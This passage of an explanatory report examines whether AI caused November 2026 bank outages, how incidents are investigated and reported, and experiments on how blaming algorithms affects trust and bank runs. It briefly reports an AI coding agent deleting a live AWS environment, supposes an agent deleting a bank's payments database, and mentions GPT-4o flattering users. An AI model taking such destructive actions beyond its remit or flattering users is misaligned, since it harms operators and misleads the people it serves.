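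Bloggers went further. Besides the post claiming that Chase branches were out of money, *People are cleaning out their bank accounts* (Mark, 2026) made the claim in its title on the evening of November 19 without a source. Neither post is evidence that anyone withdrew money, but both resemble the newspaper story in Diamond's example. Branches whose computers were down could also have turned customers away while they still had plenty of cash, and those customers might honestly have reported that the branch had none.

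### Is a run visible in the Federal Reserve's figures?

Two weekly releases from the Federal Reserve ought to help. H.4.1 includes the amount of currency in circulation, which rises when people withdraw cash, and H.8 estimates the total deposits of US commercial banks.

Currency in circulation averaged about $2.5 trillion in the week ended November 11, roughly 3% more than a year earlier, according to Lichtenberg. That week ended the day before Microsoft's outage and five days before Chase's. Deposit figures come out with a longer delay. The Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 reported that deposits rose from $19.772 trillion to $19.798 trillion in the Fed's November 6 release (*美国的银行存款从前一周的19.772万亿美元上升至19.798万亿美元*, 2026) and by another $56.5 billion in the next week's release (*美国的银行存款在最新一周增加了565亿美元*, 2026).

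These figures all describe the weeks before the banks went down, so they cannot show whether a run followed. They provide a baseline for judging how large a movement of money would have to be to stand out.

If 60 million households, a little under half of those in the country, had each withdrawn $500 in the week of the outage, the total would have been $30 billion. Currency in circulation normally grows by something like $75 billion a year, so this would have been nearly five months' growth in a week, which would be hard to miss even with people taking out cash for the holidays. The same $30 billion would not be noticeable in total deposits, because it is only about half the ordinary weekly rise reported on November 13.

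A run by large depositors would be even harder to find, because wires between banks leave total deposits unchanged. H.8 reports large and small banks separately, but that would help only if money had moved from one group to the other. The banks with trouble this time were among the very largest, and a treasurer leaving one giant bank would quite likely choose another. Banks publish balance sheets only quarterly, so money that left Chase in November and returned by New Year's Eve would not appear in them. Finding it would take confidential payment records like those Cipriani and colleagues used.

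On November 30, borrowing from the Fed's standing repo facility, which lends cash overnight against government bonds and similar securities, reached $41.7 billion, the most since the end of 2025. This was probably not a sign of a hidden bank run. *Fed Standing Repo Usage Hits Highest Since December 2025* (Cloud Y, 2026) attributes the borrowing to a Treasury settlement, the day on which investors pay the government for newly issued debt. The payments drained cash from the market and helped push the cost of overnight borrowing above 4%, which is a routine kind of squeeze. A bank losing deposits because of the November 16 outage would have needed the money that week, not two weeks later.

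A large run by households seems unlikely, because it would have caused queues and empty cash machines that reporters could hardly have missed. A quiet movement of corporate money is much harder to rule out. Chase and Bank of America are also the wrong banks to examine for a run. In March 2023 most of the money that fled went to the very largest banks, so their depositors are the least likely to panic during an outage. The same outage at a mid-sized bank with half its deposits uninsured might have gone differently.

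### A month with plenty of other bad news

The outages' effect on confidence is hard to separate from the effects of other events that autumn. Hackers hit hundreds of companies and institutions in October, so many that people called the month "Black October". On October 21 the US government's cybersecurity agency warned of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, and told users to patch immediately. That warning would have frightened some people and led many engineers to install patches.

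The stock market then had some of its worst falls since early in the COVID-19 pandemic, as investors worried that the AI boom was ending. A spy scandal also hit Nvidia, the company at the center of the boom. The White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, left on November 19. Ma writes that the White House removed him, but the *New York Times* reported that he had stepped down. Nobody reported a connection with the outages. The next day, CNN reported that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of its national criminal database, the second in a few months.

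On October 13, news broke that regulators had fined Bank of America $1.2 billion for failing to properly monitor and report possible financial crimes. The fine had nothing to do with the bank's computers or its ability to pay depositors, but a customer who couldn't log in on November 16 might have remembered it.

United Fidelity Bank closed on November 27, eleven days after a wave of bank outages. The timing is the only evidence that the outages contributed, and it could be a coincidence. Correia and colleagues found in historical records that American banks that fail have usually been deteriorating for years. Showing that the outages played a part would take evidence about United Fidelity itself, such as withdrawals that sped up after November 16.

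## How soon can anyone know whether AI caused an outage?

Engineers can often tell within hours which change broke a system. Learning why it did so much damage can take months, and people may never agree on whether AI was to blame. People start guessing much sooner. On the day Chase and other banks had trouble in November 2026, *Wait, Why Did Every Major Bank Just Go Down?* (Tangermann, 2026) reported widespread speculation about AI. BNN Bloomberg's *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) followed within three days, and Bank of America's chief executive gave his explanation five days after that.

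### From repair to review

After an outage, engineers' first job is to restore service, which can destroy evidence of the cause. Restarting a server clears its memory, and rebuilding it may wipe its logs, the automatic records of what each program did and when. Careful engineers copy both first, but a bank with millions of customers locked out is under pressure to skip that step. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, accepts in its *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) that firms will typically leave in-depth analysis until a review after the incident.

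Investigators then put the logs from different machines into one sequence. This is difficult because the machines' clocks may disagree by more than the time the failure took to spread. Next they separate the trigger from the underlying weakness. At the Bank of New York in 1985, the trigger was a record day of transfers and the weakness was software that failed at 32,000 transactions. An investigator who looked only at the trigger would have concluded that the bank was too busy. Finally, some organizations publish a review, though many keep theirs private.

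### Who decided?

Investigators can often reproduce a failure in ordinary software by giving it the same input. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and take actions, may do something different the second time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need to explain an agent's behavior, including the exact model version and settings, the instructions and outside information the model received, its written reasoning, and a record of every tool it used.

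They group the possible causes into design and training, the circumstances of the task, and errors in carrying it out. Suppose an agent deletes a bank's payments database. Its training may have made it too likely to start over, an engineer may have given it more access than it needed, and it may have misread an error message. All of these could be true at once.

Even complete records might not show whether AI caused an outage, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its action. Developers can also struggle to explain a model's behavior. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

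The records may also disappear. Ezell and his coauthors reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers could arrange for no storage at all. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of attacks on AI agents should contain. They point out that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months but doesn't specify fields for recording an agent's use of tools or the tasks it hands to other agents. These logging rules apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which probably excludes a bank's coding assistant, and the EU has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

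Human approval makes the record more misleading. If a model proposes a change and an engineer approves it, the change history shows the engineer's name and the time of approval. It may not show that a model wrote the code or how long the engineer spent reading it. Code that someone copies from a chatbot and submits as their own may leave no trace of AI.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that there may be "no single truth" about such incidents, because people and agents interact in complicated ways. That seems too pessimistic about the events themselves, since a good log will show whether an agent issued the command to delete something. People can agree on that and still argue about whether to blame the agent, the engineer who approved its plan or the manager who told everyone to work faster.

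### CrowdStrike: one bad update

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. The crashes affected 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*, and disrupted airlines, banks, media and healthcare. Many people first suspected a cyberattack, which was reasonable because so many machines had failed at once.

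CrowdStrike corrected the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes, so its engineers must already have had a good idea of what had gone wrong. The next day, the company's *Technical Details* (2024) attributed the crashes to a logic error and said they had nothing to do with a cyberattack. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), dated July 24, explained that the update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, and promised a full root cause analysis later.

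The company could be confident so quickly because it had made one change at a known minute. The crashes affected only machines that were online during those 78 minutes and received the update. Its statement was also easy to believe, since a security company has little reason to blame itself for an attack by somebody else.

Banks will seldom have such clear evidence. With 4,000 people patching Bank of America's software, several changes might easily have gone live in the hour before a failure. Engineers would then have to undo them one at a time, or search the logs for the one that caused the failure.

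### The Iberian blackout: eleven months

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025. *Iberian Peninsula blackout sparks spread of false theories online* (Jones, 2025) describes claims that Russia, Morocco or North Korea had attacked the grid. One post quoted Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, accusing Russia at a press conference where she did not appear.

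A more plausible falsehood reached the mainstream press around 4 p.m. It blamed a "rare atmospheric phenomenon" and cited REN, Portugal's grid operator. Several outlets picked it up from a Reuters alert that the agency later deleted, according to Maldita.es (2025), a Spanish fact-checking site. The message claimed that extreme temperatures in Spain had caused "induced atmospheric vibration" in high-voltage lines. REN denied on Tuesday that it had issued the message. Its real statement, released on Monday afternoon, blamed a large voltage fluctuation in the Spanish grid, according to Live Science's *What is 'induced atmospheric vibration' and did it really cause power outages*. A careful reader that evening could have found two explanations credited to REN, both in technical language.

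By Tuesday the power was back. Eduardo Prieto of Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, said nobody had broken into its control systems, according to Independent on Saturday (2025). The operator also ruled out human error and the weather, and thought the likely cause was a sudden disconnection involving two power plants in the southwest. The same day, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, declined to rule out a cyberattack, and the high court was investigating possible sabotage. These positions were compatible, because Red Eléctrica could vouch for its own computers but other companies' systems might also have been involved.

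The formal investigation took far longer. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the timetable in *28 April 2025 Blackout*. On May 12, ENTSO-E set up a 49-member expert panel with two leaders from unaffected grid operators in Austria and Hungary. The panel first reconstructed the sequence of events, which it published on October 3, 158 days after the blackout. It then analyzed root causes and published its final report on March 20, 2026, 326 days after the blackout.

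The panel found many interacting factors, including oscillations in the grid and gaps in voltage control. Voltage rose quickly, power plants disconnected one after another, and the system collapsed. Red Eléctrica had been right about the disconnections, but they were part of a longer chain of failures. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* notes that people had meanwhile used the blackout to question Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close nuclear plants. People on either side of that argument had most of a year to blame whatever they already disliked before the panel reported its findings.

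### Amazon and the Financial Times

The AWS interruption of December 2025, which involved the AI coding tool Kiro, was much smaller, and people still disagree about whether to call it an AI failure.

The public learned of the interruption about two months later, when the Financial Times reported it. Amazon said it affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The company argued that the same permissions error could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands.

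Amazon is right that the failure couldn't have happened without the permissions, but that doesn't rule out the AI tool as a cause. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, though most wouldn't do so to fix a small fault. According to GeekWire, a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent work without human intervention. Amazon's remedy also suggests that permissions weren't the only problem. The company made review by a second person mandatory for access to live systems, which guards against bad decisions as well as bad permission settings.

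The Financial Stability Board's format defines a root cause as one that must have led to the incident, and a contributory cause as one that could do so only in combination with other failings. On the newspaper's account, the permissions and the tool's decision were both contributory, since neither would have done harm alone. But a completed form must name at least one root cause, so whoever filled it in would have to choose one anyway.

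Both sides had interests in the outcome. Amazon sells Kiro, and news outlets get a better headline from "AI deletes the system" than from "engineer sets permissions wrongly". Amazon called the report of a second AWS incident "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened, though elsewhere in Amazon. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) relayed another Financial Times report, about an internal Amazon briefing that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. That makes it harder to regard AI's involvement in December as a coincidence, though it isn't specific evidence about Cost Explorer.

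### The legal deadlines

Regulators want to hear about a serious outage long before anyone has established its cause. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the reporting deadlines under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). If a bank notices an outage at 9 a.m. on Monday and classifies it as major at 11 a.m., it must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying it, by 3 p.m., and in any case within 24 hours of noticing it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, so by Thursday afternoon. The final report is due within a month of the intermediate report or its latest update.

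The first notice has to describe the outage, but it has to give the origin only "where available". Root causes are required only in the final report, so a supervisor may go more than a month without a formal statement of whether AI was involved.

The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) sets the main deadline for US banks. A bank must tell its main federal regulator about a serious incident as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that it has occurred. The rule covers accidents as well as attacks, although two commenters wanted to exclude accidents. Companies that provide services to banks must also warn them about a disruption likely to last four hours or more.

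| | When the firm must report | When it must give the root cause |
|---|---|---|
| EU (DORA) | 4 hours after classifying the outage as major, at most 24 hours after noticing it; again within 72 hours | In the final report, a month after the last intermediate one |
| US banks | 36 hours after determining that a serious incident has occurred | The 36-hour notice is an early warning, with no later report on causes |
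| Financial Stability Board format | Sets no deadline | Mainly in the final report |

The Board's format is a common template that national authorities can adopt in whole or in part. It has 87 items and a list of 27 underlying causes, including ransomware, spam and poor control of software changes. AI is not on the list, so a bank would have to mention it in the free-text notes. A supervisor counting AI-related outages across banks would have to read those notes. The format lets a bank record rumour and disinformation as kinds of disruption.

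All these reports go to supervisors. Depositors learn the cause when a bank chooses to publish it, an official mentions it or somebody leaks it.

### After an hour, a day and a month

An hour into an outage, a bank usually has a list of recent changes to its systems. If it reverses one and service returns, it has fixed the problem and has good evidence of what triggered it. Outsiders know almost nothing at that point, and anyone who blames AI is guessing.

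After a day, the bank can often name the system that failed and say whether it has seen signs of an intruder, though an attack may have left signs it hasn't found yet. If an AI agent made the change through its own account, the bank can probably confirm that too. If an engineer submitted code that a model had written, the bank may have to ask the engineer, who may be reluctant to answer.

A month is usually enough to reconstruct a failure inside one company and find the weakness behind it. A failure that involves several companies takes longer, and the Iberian panel had met only once after a month. By then, it may also be getting harder to find out why a model proposed a particular change. A provider that deletes its records after 30 days could do so before the bank's final report under DORA is due, unless the bank has kept copies or asked the provider to keep them.

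In all three cases, the operators' first explanations held up better than the rumours. CrowdStrike added detail to its account but did not withdraw it, and the Iberian panel included the grid operators' early statements in a longer explanation. Amazon still attributes the problem to "user error", though it has clarified its account of the second incident. The explanations that did not hold up, such as the atmospheric vibration and the von der Leyen quotation, came from people with no access to the systems.

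Three famous cases can't show how often companies get their first explanation wrong, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. An outside panel spent months checking the grid operators' statements, while Amazon's explanation depends largely on its own records.

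## Does blaming AI frighten people more than blaming something else?

Depositors usually hear and act on an explanation for an outage long before investigators confirm one. Blaming AI might alarm them more than blaming "a technical issue" or a careless engineer. Several banks may depend on the same AI model or supplier, so a failure at one suggests that others could fail too. People also seem to draw wider conclusions from a machine's mistake than from a person's.

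Experiments support the second reason, but others have found that people forgive a company more easily when a program made the mistake. Both findings can be true because the experiments measured different things. Together they suggest that blaming AI makes people more suspicious of other banks without making them much angrier at the one that failed. This is an inference, since the experiments didn't study banks that had gone offline.

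### One bank's trouble as news about another

Economists call it information contagion when bad news about one bank makes people doubt others. *Information Contagion and Bank Herding* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2008) models banks whose loans depend partly on a common factor. When one bank has bad news, lenders conclude that the common factor has probably turned bad, and they charge other banks more to borrow. This can happen even if the banks owe each other nothing. Bank owners respond by making their banks' investments more alike.

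*Information Contagion and Systemic Risk* gives an example from September 2008, when a money market fund became insolvent because of its large exposure to Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that had just failed. Investors then ran on money market funds in general, which many of them treat like bank accounts. A policy note from SUERF, a network of European economists and central bankers, describes Ahnert and Bertsch's related theory of "wake-up calls", in which trouble in one place prompts investors to check their exposure elsewhere. These checks could be harmless, since investors may find nothing wrong.

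These theories are mostly about losses. A shared AI model is a different kind of common factor, because its failure shows that other banks' computers may stop working but reveals little about their loans.

### How an AI headline changes the odds

Suppose a bank goes down and a depositor at another bank wonders whether hers is next. If the cause was local, such as an expired certificate, the chance of an outage at her bank is 2%. If the cause was a shared weakness, the chance is 30%. She doesn't know which it was. If she thinks a shared fault has probability s, the risk to her bank is

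0.30 × s + 0.02 × (1 − s).

With s at 10%, the risk is 4.8%. Then she reads that AI caused the outage. She assumes that banks all use much the same AI, so she raises s to 60%, and the risk rises to 18.8%, nearly four times as high. A false attribution has the same effect until somebody corrects it. If she only half believes the correction and lowers s to 30%, the risk is still 10.4%, more than double its original level.

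The numbers are made up. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, justifies the jump from 10% to 60% only if she thinks a headline blaming AI is 13.5 times as likely after a shared fault as after a local one. If people are quick to blame AI, as they were when flights stopped in November, the headline is much weaker evidence. If she thinks the headline is only three times as likely after a shared fault, she should raise s to 25%, which makes the risk to her bank 9%.

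Blaming AI can even reassure customers, because it gives them a reason for the outage other than the bank running out of money. The earlier example assumed that one in 100 sound banks was down, so a customer who saw an error page should have put the chance that her bank was failing at about 1%. If she is sure that a shared fault has knocked out 30% of sound banks, that chance falls to about 0.03%, and the expected loss for the company with $4.75 million uninsured falls from about $4,700 to about $160. A treasurer who believes the AI explanation therefore has less reason to fear that her bank is insolvent and more reason to fear losing access to money, both there and at other banks. The reassurance disappears if she takes "AI did it" to mean that attackers used AI.

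### Losing confidence in a machine

A rational depositor would react to AI only because of what it implies about other banks. Real people may react more strongly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. Participants forecast how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their cash bonus. In most of the experiments, that person was the participant. Before choosing, some participants had seen how the model's forecasts turned out, some had seen how a person's did, some had seen both, and some neither.

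The model forecast better than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Even so, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model beat the person, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing a person's larger errors significantly lowered confidence in the person in only one of the four experiments that tested this.

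People don't necessarily start out distrusting algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The distrust seems to come from seeing the machine fail, and the kind of failure may matter too. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people inferred too much from AI failures at tasks that humans find easy. For example, if an AI found flaws that experts had missed for years and then broke a login page, customers might conclude that it was bad at other tasks too, though the mistake would be weak evidence of that.

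Unlike these participants, bank customers can't choose whether a model or a person runs their bank's computers, but they can switch banks. How much safer another bank looks depends on whether they think its AI would fail too.

### From one algorithm to the next

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested that kind of inference in 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read an article, adapted from a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make a mistake, and the second group rated a person doing that job. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.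 The gap was also about half a point in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans and among 202 people who worked or had trained in computing and technology.

Longoni and colleagues propose that this happens because people think algorithms are all alike. In a larger experiment, 502 participants rated how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing such work in different states were to one another. They gave the algorithms 5.60 and the people 4.46, and this difference accounted statistically for about 70% of the gap in expected errors. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common. The gap shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero.

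Human oversight also removed the effect. People who had read about a failed algorithm rated the chance of error at 5.39 if another state's algorithm would make the final decision, but at 4.30 if it would only assist a human decision-maker. After a person's failure, the rating for another person working alone was 4.60.

The experiment most relevant to contagion between banks compared algorithms, people and organizations. The 299 participants thought one algorithm's failure made another algorithm fairly likely to fail (5.14). They thought failure was less likely to carry over from one person to another (4.46) or from one brand to another (4.21). So "the AI failed" may make people more suspicious of other banks than "Chase failed" does, even when both describe the same outage.

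People also seemed less willing to deal with the organization using the algorithm. After reading about one failure, 200 participants rated their trust in a different police department at 2.52 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. That is the largest gap in the series, but everyone in that experiment had read about a failure before rating a police department, so some of the gap may reflect an existing dislike of police algorithms.

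Longoni and colleagues treat this generalizing as a likely mistake, because government agencies buy or build their systems separately. It is less clearly a mistake in banking, because if several banks rent the same model, a depositor is right to assume that their AI is alike. Hurried patching is another weakness that banks can share. Some extra suspicion of software is reasonable, since two states can buy the same software, while a careless clerk works for only one of them.

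### Forgiving the company

Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found what looks like the opposite. In a preliminary study, 403 people read about an investment firm. Participants' average opinion of the firm was 4.55 if they read that a financial algorithm's error had lost customers' money, and 3.63 if they read that a financial manager's error had. Among those who read about no error, opinions were similar whether the firm relied on algorithms (5.55) or employees (5.31).

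Their explanation is that people blame a program less because they don't think it can intend or plan anything. In an experiment about a car recall, 251 participants rated an algorithm's capacity to think and act at 3.65, against 4.87 for the company's employees. They also held the algorithm less responsible for the harm (4.53 against 5.11).

Participants also acted on this leniency. They gave an average of 20.7 cents of their pay to a charity through a company whose algorithm had written an offensive advertisement, compared with 7.8 cents when its managers had written it. In another experiment, an error disrupted an online task, and participants were more willing to repeat the task if they had learned that an algorithm was responsible. That is the closest any of these experiments came to an outage, though participants lost some time and had no savings at stake.

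How lenient people are depends on what the algorithm is like, what it was doing and how the company responds. In each experiment, Srinivasan and Abi asked participants for their opinion of the organization, and higher scores mean a more favorable opinion.

| What went wrong | Detail that varied | Algorithm at fault | People at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses at an investment firm | Plain algorithm | 4.25 | 3.63 |
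| | Algorithm named Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive posts on Twitter | Plain algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| | Machine learning algorithm | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| University wrongly rejected applicants | Judging test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| | Judging personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Clothing retailer's stylists misled customers | Customer not involved | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| | Customer chose with the stylist | 3.41 | 3.48 |
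| Car defect | Company adds technological supervision | 4.71 | 4.15 |
| | Company adds human supervision | 4.13 | 4.63 |

People judged an organization less harshly for an algorithm's error than for a person's, but this difference disappeared when the algorithm had a human name, used machine learning or interacted with the customer. They judged the organization more harshly for the algorithm's error when the task called for personal judgment, such as rating an applicant's kindness, or when the company promised more human supervision after the error.

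Most people now use "AI" to mean systems that learn from data, often have names and usually talk to their users. Such systems are much more like the algorithms whose failures people judged harshly in these experiments than the plain one whose failures they judged more leniently. A company whose machine learning system failed did about as badly as one whose employees failed, and worse than one whose ordinary software failed. People may therefore think less of a bank if they hear that the cause was AI rather than a software fault. If they would otherwise have heard that an engineer made a mistake, blaming AI may make little difference.

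Most of these gaps are around half a point, and several only just pass the usual statistical test, which would happen about one time in 20 even if there were no real effect. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single row of the table. For one experiment, the accepted manuscript gives averages of 3.19 and 2.49 pieces of advice for the two groups but 2.52 for everybody together, which can't be right if the groups were of similar size.

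Two studies of human supervision asked different questions, which helps explain why their results appear to contradict each other. Longoni and colleagues asked whether a different system would fail, and found that human supervision stopped suspicion from spreading to other algorithms. Srinivasan and Abi asked for people's opinion of the company whose algorithm had failed, and found that promising human supervision hurt the company. People may also hear such a promise as an admission that nobody was watching before.

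The same difference probably explains why one team found people harsher on algorithms and the other found them more lenient. Blame and expected risk are separate judgments. A customer can think a bank was unlucky with its software and still think every bank with similar software is in danger. Expected risk matters more in a run. A treasurer who has forgiven her bank will still move the company's money if she expects to lose access to it again.

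### A random forecast

In Diamond's model, even an irrelevant public signal could start a run. *Do Sunspots Matter?* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2014) tested this in a laboratory. In each session, ten players with money in a pretend bank played six practice rounds and 50 that counted. Each round, they chose whether to withdraw or wait, and their choices determined what they earned. Before choosing, they all saw the same forecast, either that many players would withdraw or that few would. The forecasts were random, and players were told this in the instructions, along with the fact that the experimenter knew no more than they did about what would happen.

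The experimenters ran six sessions at each of three tipping points. At the 80% tipping point, waiting paid better unless more than 80% of players withdrew. Nearly everybody waited, and withdrawals averaged 0.21 after a reassuring forecast and 0.26 after an alarming one. At the 10% tipping point, nearly everybody withdrew, and the averages were 8.09 and 8.78 respectively.

The forecasts had a large effect when the tipping point was 30%. Players made about five more withdrawals after an alarming forecast than after a reassuring one. In four of the six sessions they followed the forecasts throughout, and an average of about eight of the ten players withdrew after alarming ones. In the other two they followed the forecasts at first, but some of the reassuring ones didn't come true, and by the end most players were withdrawing whatever the forecast. The published version, *Strategic uncertainty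 and the power of extrinsic signals* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2019), also concludes that people respond strongly to an irrelevant signal only when they are very unsure what others will do.

Diamond's example bank has a tipping point of 56%. In an earlier experiment without forecasts, Arifovic, Jiang and Xu found that groups settled on waiting whenever the tipping point was 50% or higher, so players would probably have ignored a random forecast about his bank. The forecasts influenced players when the bank needed 70% of its depositors to stay (a tipping point of 30%), where waiting and withdrawing were both reasonable choices.

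The experiment is only loosely comparable to an AI headline. The experimenters fixed the number of withdrawals in the practice rounds so that the forecasts came true, which taught players to take them seriously, but nobody has trained the public to withdraw money when AI is in the news. The forecasts were also about withdrawals, while "AI caused the outage" is about computers. The November posts claiming that people were emptying their accounts are much closer to the forecasts. Blaming AI would have to cause withdrawals indirectly, by making each depositor think the others were frightened.

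### How worried people already are

People who are already uneasy about technology generalize more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm. Longoni and colleagues asked 400 participants to rate their discomfort with new technology on a five-point scale, then showed them a story about a failure. Only people who scored above about 3.2 were significantly more suspicious of a second algorithm than of a second person. The average score was 3.4, so this level of discomfort was not unusual.

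YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 18 to 21 poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. A large minority of the public would therefore already be worried about AI when an infrastructure failure was blamed on it.

Still, that worry may not explain how people reacted in November, when Democrats were about as likely as Republicans to suspect a coordinated cyberattack. If fear of AI had been driving the suspicion, Democrats should have been more suspicious. This evidence is weak, because the question about the outages didn't mention AI, and someone can think AI's risks are very serious because of jobs or weapons without connecting them to a checking account.

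### An experiment that could settle it

Neither Longoni and colleagues nor Srinivasan and Abi varied the stated cause of a bank outage. They usually compared an algorithm with a person, but an outage not blamed on AI would often be blamed on an ordinary software fault or a cyberattack.

A better experiment would give participants real money in one of two banks and tell them that the first bank had gone offline for a day. Each group would read the same notice with a different cause: a failure of the bank's own AI system, a bad repair to a flaw that AI had found, attackers using AI, attackers without AI, an ordinary software fault, an employee's mistake, or no explanation. Half of each group would learn that only the first bank used the system or had made the change, and the other half that most banks had. When service returned, participants would choose whether to leave their money in or pay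 a small fee to withdraw it. They would also estimate how likely the second bank was to go offline and how many others would withdraw.

The second bank's depositors would provide the most useful result. If people fear a shared weakness, these depositors should withdraw just as often after a shared software fault as after a shared AI failure, and seldom after a failure confined to the first bank. If people fear AI itself, these depositors should withdraw more often after an AI failure, even when they know their own bank doesn't use that system. Halfway through, the experimenters could announce that the AI explanation was wrong and see how many people put their money back.

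The experiment would need to be large. If 10% of people withdrew after an ordinary software fault, detecting a rise to 15% would take nearly 700 people in each group, while Longoni and colleagues typically had about 100. If participants played against one another, as they did for Arifovic and Jiang, one nervous player could lead the rest to withdraw, so the experimenters would have to treat each session, rather than each person, as one observation. Students and online volunteers would be poor stand-ins for the few hundred corporate treasurers who moved most of the money in March 2023, so some participants should be treasurers.

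Researchers with access to confidential payment records could test the same thing outside the laboratory. The next time a news story names an AI supplier as the cause of a bank's outage, they could compare outflows at other banks that use the supplier with outflows at similar banks that don't. If money leaves both groups equally, depositors are reacting to the word "AI" or to the outage itself. If it leaves mainly the banks that use the supplier, depositors are reacting to a shared weakness.

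## How would an outage blamed on AI turn into a run?

For an outage blamed on AI to become a run, customers would first have to lose service for long enough to want an explanation, hear that AI was responsible, and begin to doubt banks that were still working. Enough of them would then have to withdraw money to leave a bank short of cash. In November 2026 there were outages blamed on AI and plenty of public suspicion, but no sign of large withdrawals.

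### Where the sequence usually stops

Most outages last only minutes or hours, and customers who can soon log in again have little reason to ask what went wrong.

Somebody then has to blame AI for the outage while depositors are still worried. In November, the account of rushed patches came out two days after Chase's systems failed, and by then the worst of the trouble had passed.

Depositors also have to believe that their own bank could be next, and they have some reason to. Rodríguez Fernández (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, points out that banks rely on a few common operating systems and payment networks, and that three suppliers provide 44% of the outside AI models that British financial firms use, up from 18% in 2022. But every bank that keeps working is evidence against a shared fault. In the earlier example, a headline blaming AI persuaded a depositor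 that there was a 60% chance of a shared fault. A shared fault would take down 30% of banks, and a local one 2%. If she then saw ten other banks working normally, she should lower her estimate to about 5%, assuming that either kind of fault hits each bank independently.

Doubt must then lead to withdrawals. Fear of an outage is a weaker motive to withdraw than fear that the bank will fail, because customers who stay lose nothing when others leave first, as at TSB. A treasurer who worries only about unreliable computers could reasonably wait until next month to open a second account. She would hurry only if she also expected other people's precautionary withdrawals to use up the bank's cash, which is the same tipping point as before.

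In Duffie and Younger's account, a credible report of an attack on Bank A leads large depositors at Bank B to see a higher chance that their own bank is under attack, and some withdraw as a precaution. Others follow because they expect those withdrawals to leave Bank B short of cash. Duffie and Younger suspect that loyalty would slow this less than an ordinary run, because clients can move money to protect their access to it without implying that the bank is a bad credit risk. They also cite a June 2014 run on the Bulgarian bank FIB, which followed phishing emails claiming that it was short of cash. Depositors were already nervous because another Bulgarian bank had recently got into trouble.

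Finally, the withdrawals have to exceed the cash the bank can raise in time. The banks that survived the runs of March 2023 mostly did so by borrowing.

If each of the four steps after an outage had a one-in-five chance of following the one before, only one outage in 625 would leave a bank short of cash. The one-in-five figure is made up, and the calculation treats all banks alike. Several of the steps would be more likely at a bank with known losses and many uninsured deposits, so most of the risk probably lies with a small number of banks.

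### Who would leave, and where they would go

| | Why they would move money | Where it would go | How the bank would lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households, mostly insured | To pay for food and bills if the outage returns | Cash, or a second account at another bank | Slowly, in small amounts |
| Firms with uninsured deposits | To meet payroll, and to avoid a loss above the insurance limit | A bigger bank, or a money market fund that holds government debt | Within hours, in a few large wires |
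| Wholesale lenders | To be sure of getting their cash back on the due date | Treasury bills, government money market funds or the Fed | By not renewing loans as they mature, often overnight |

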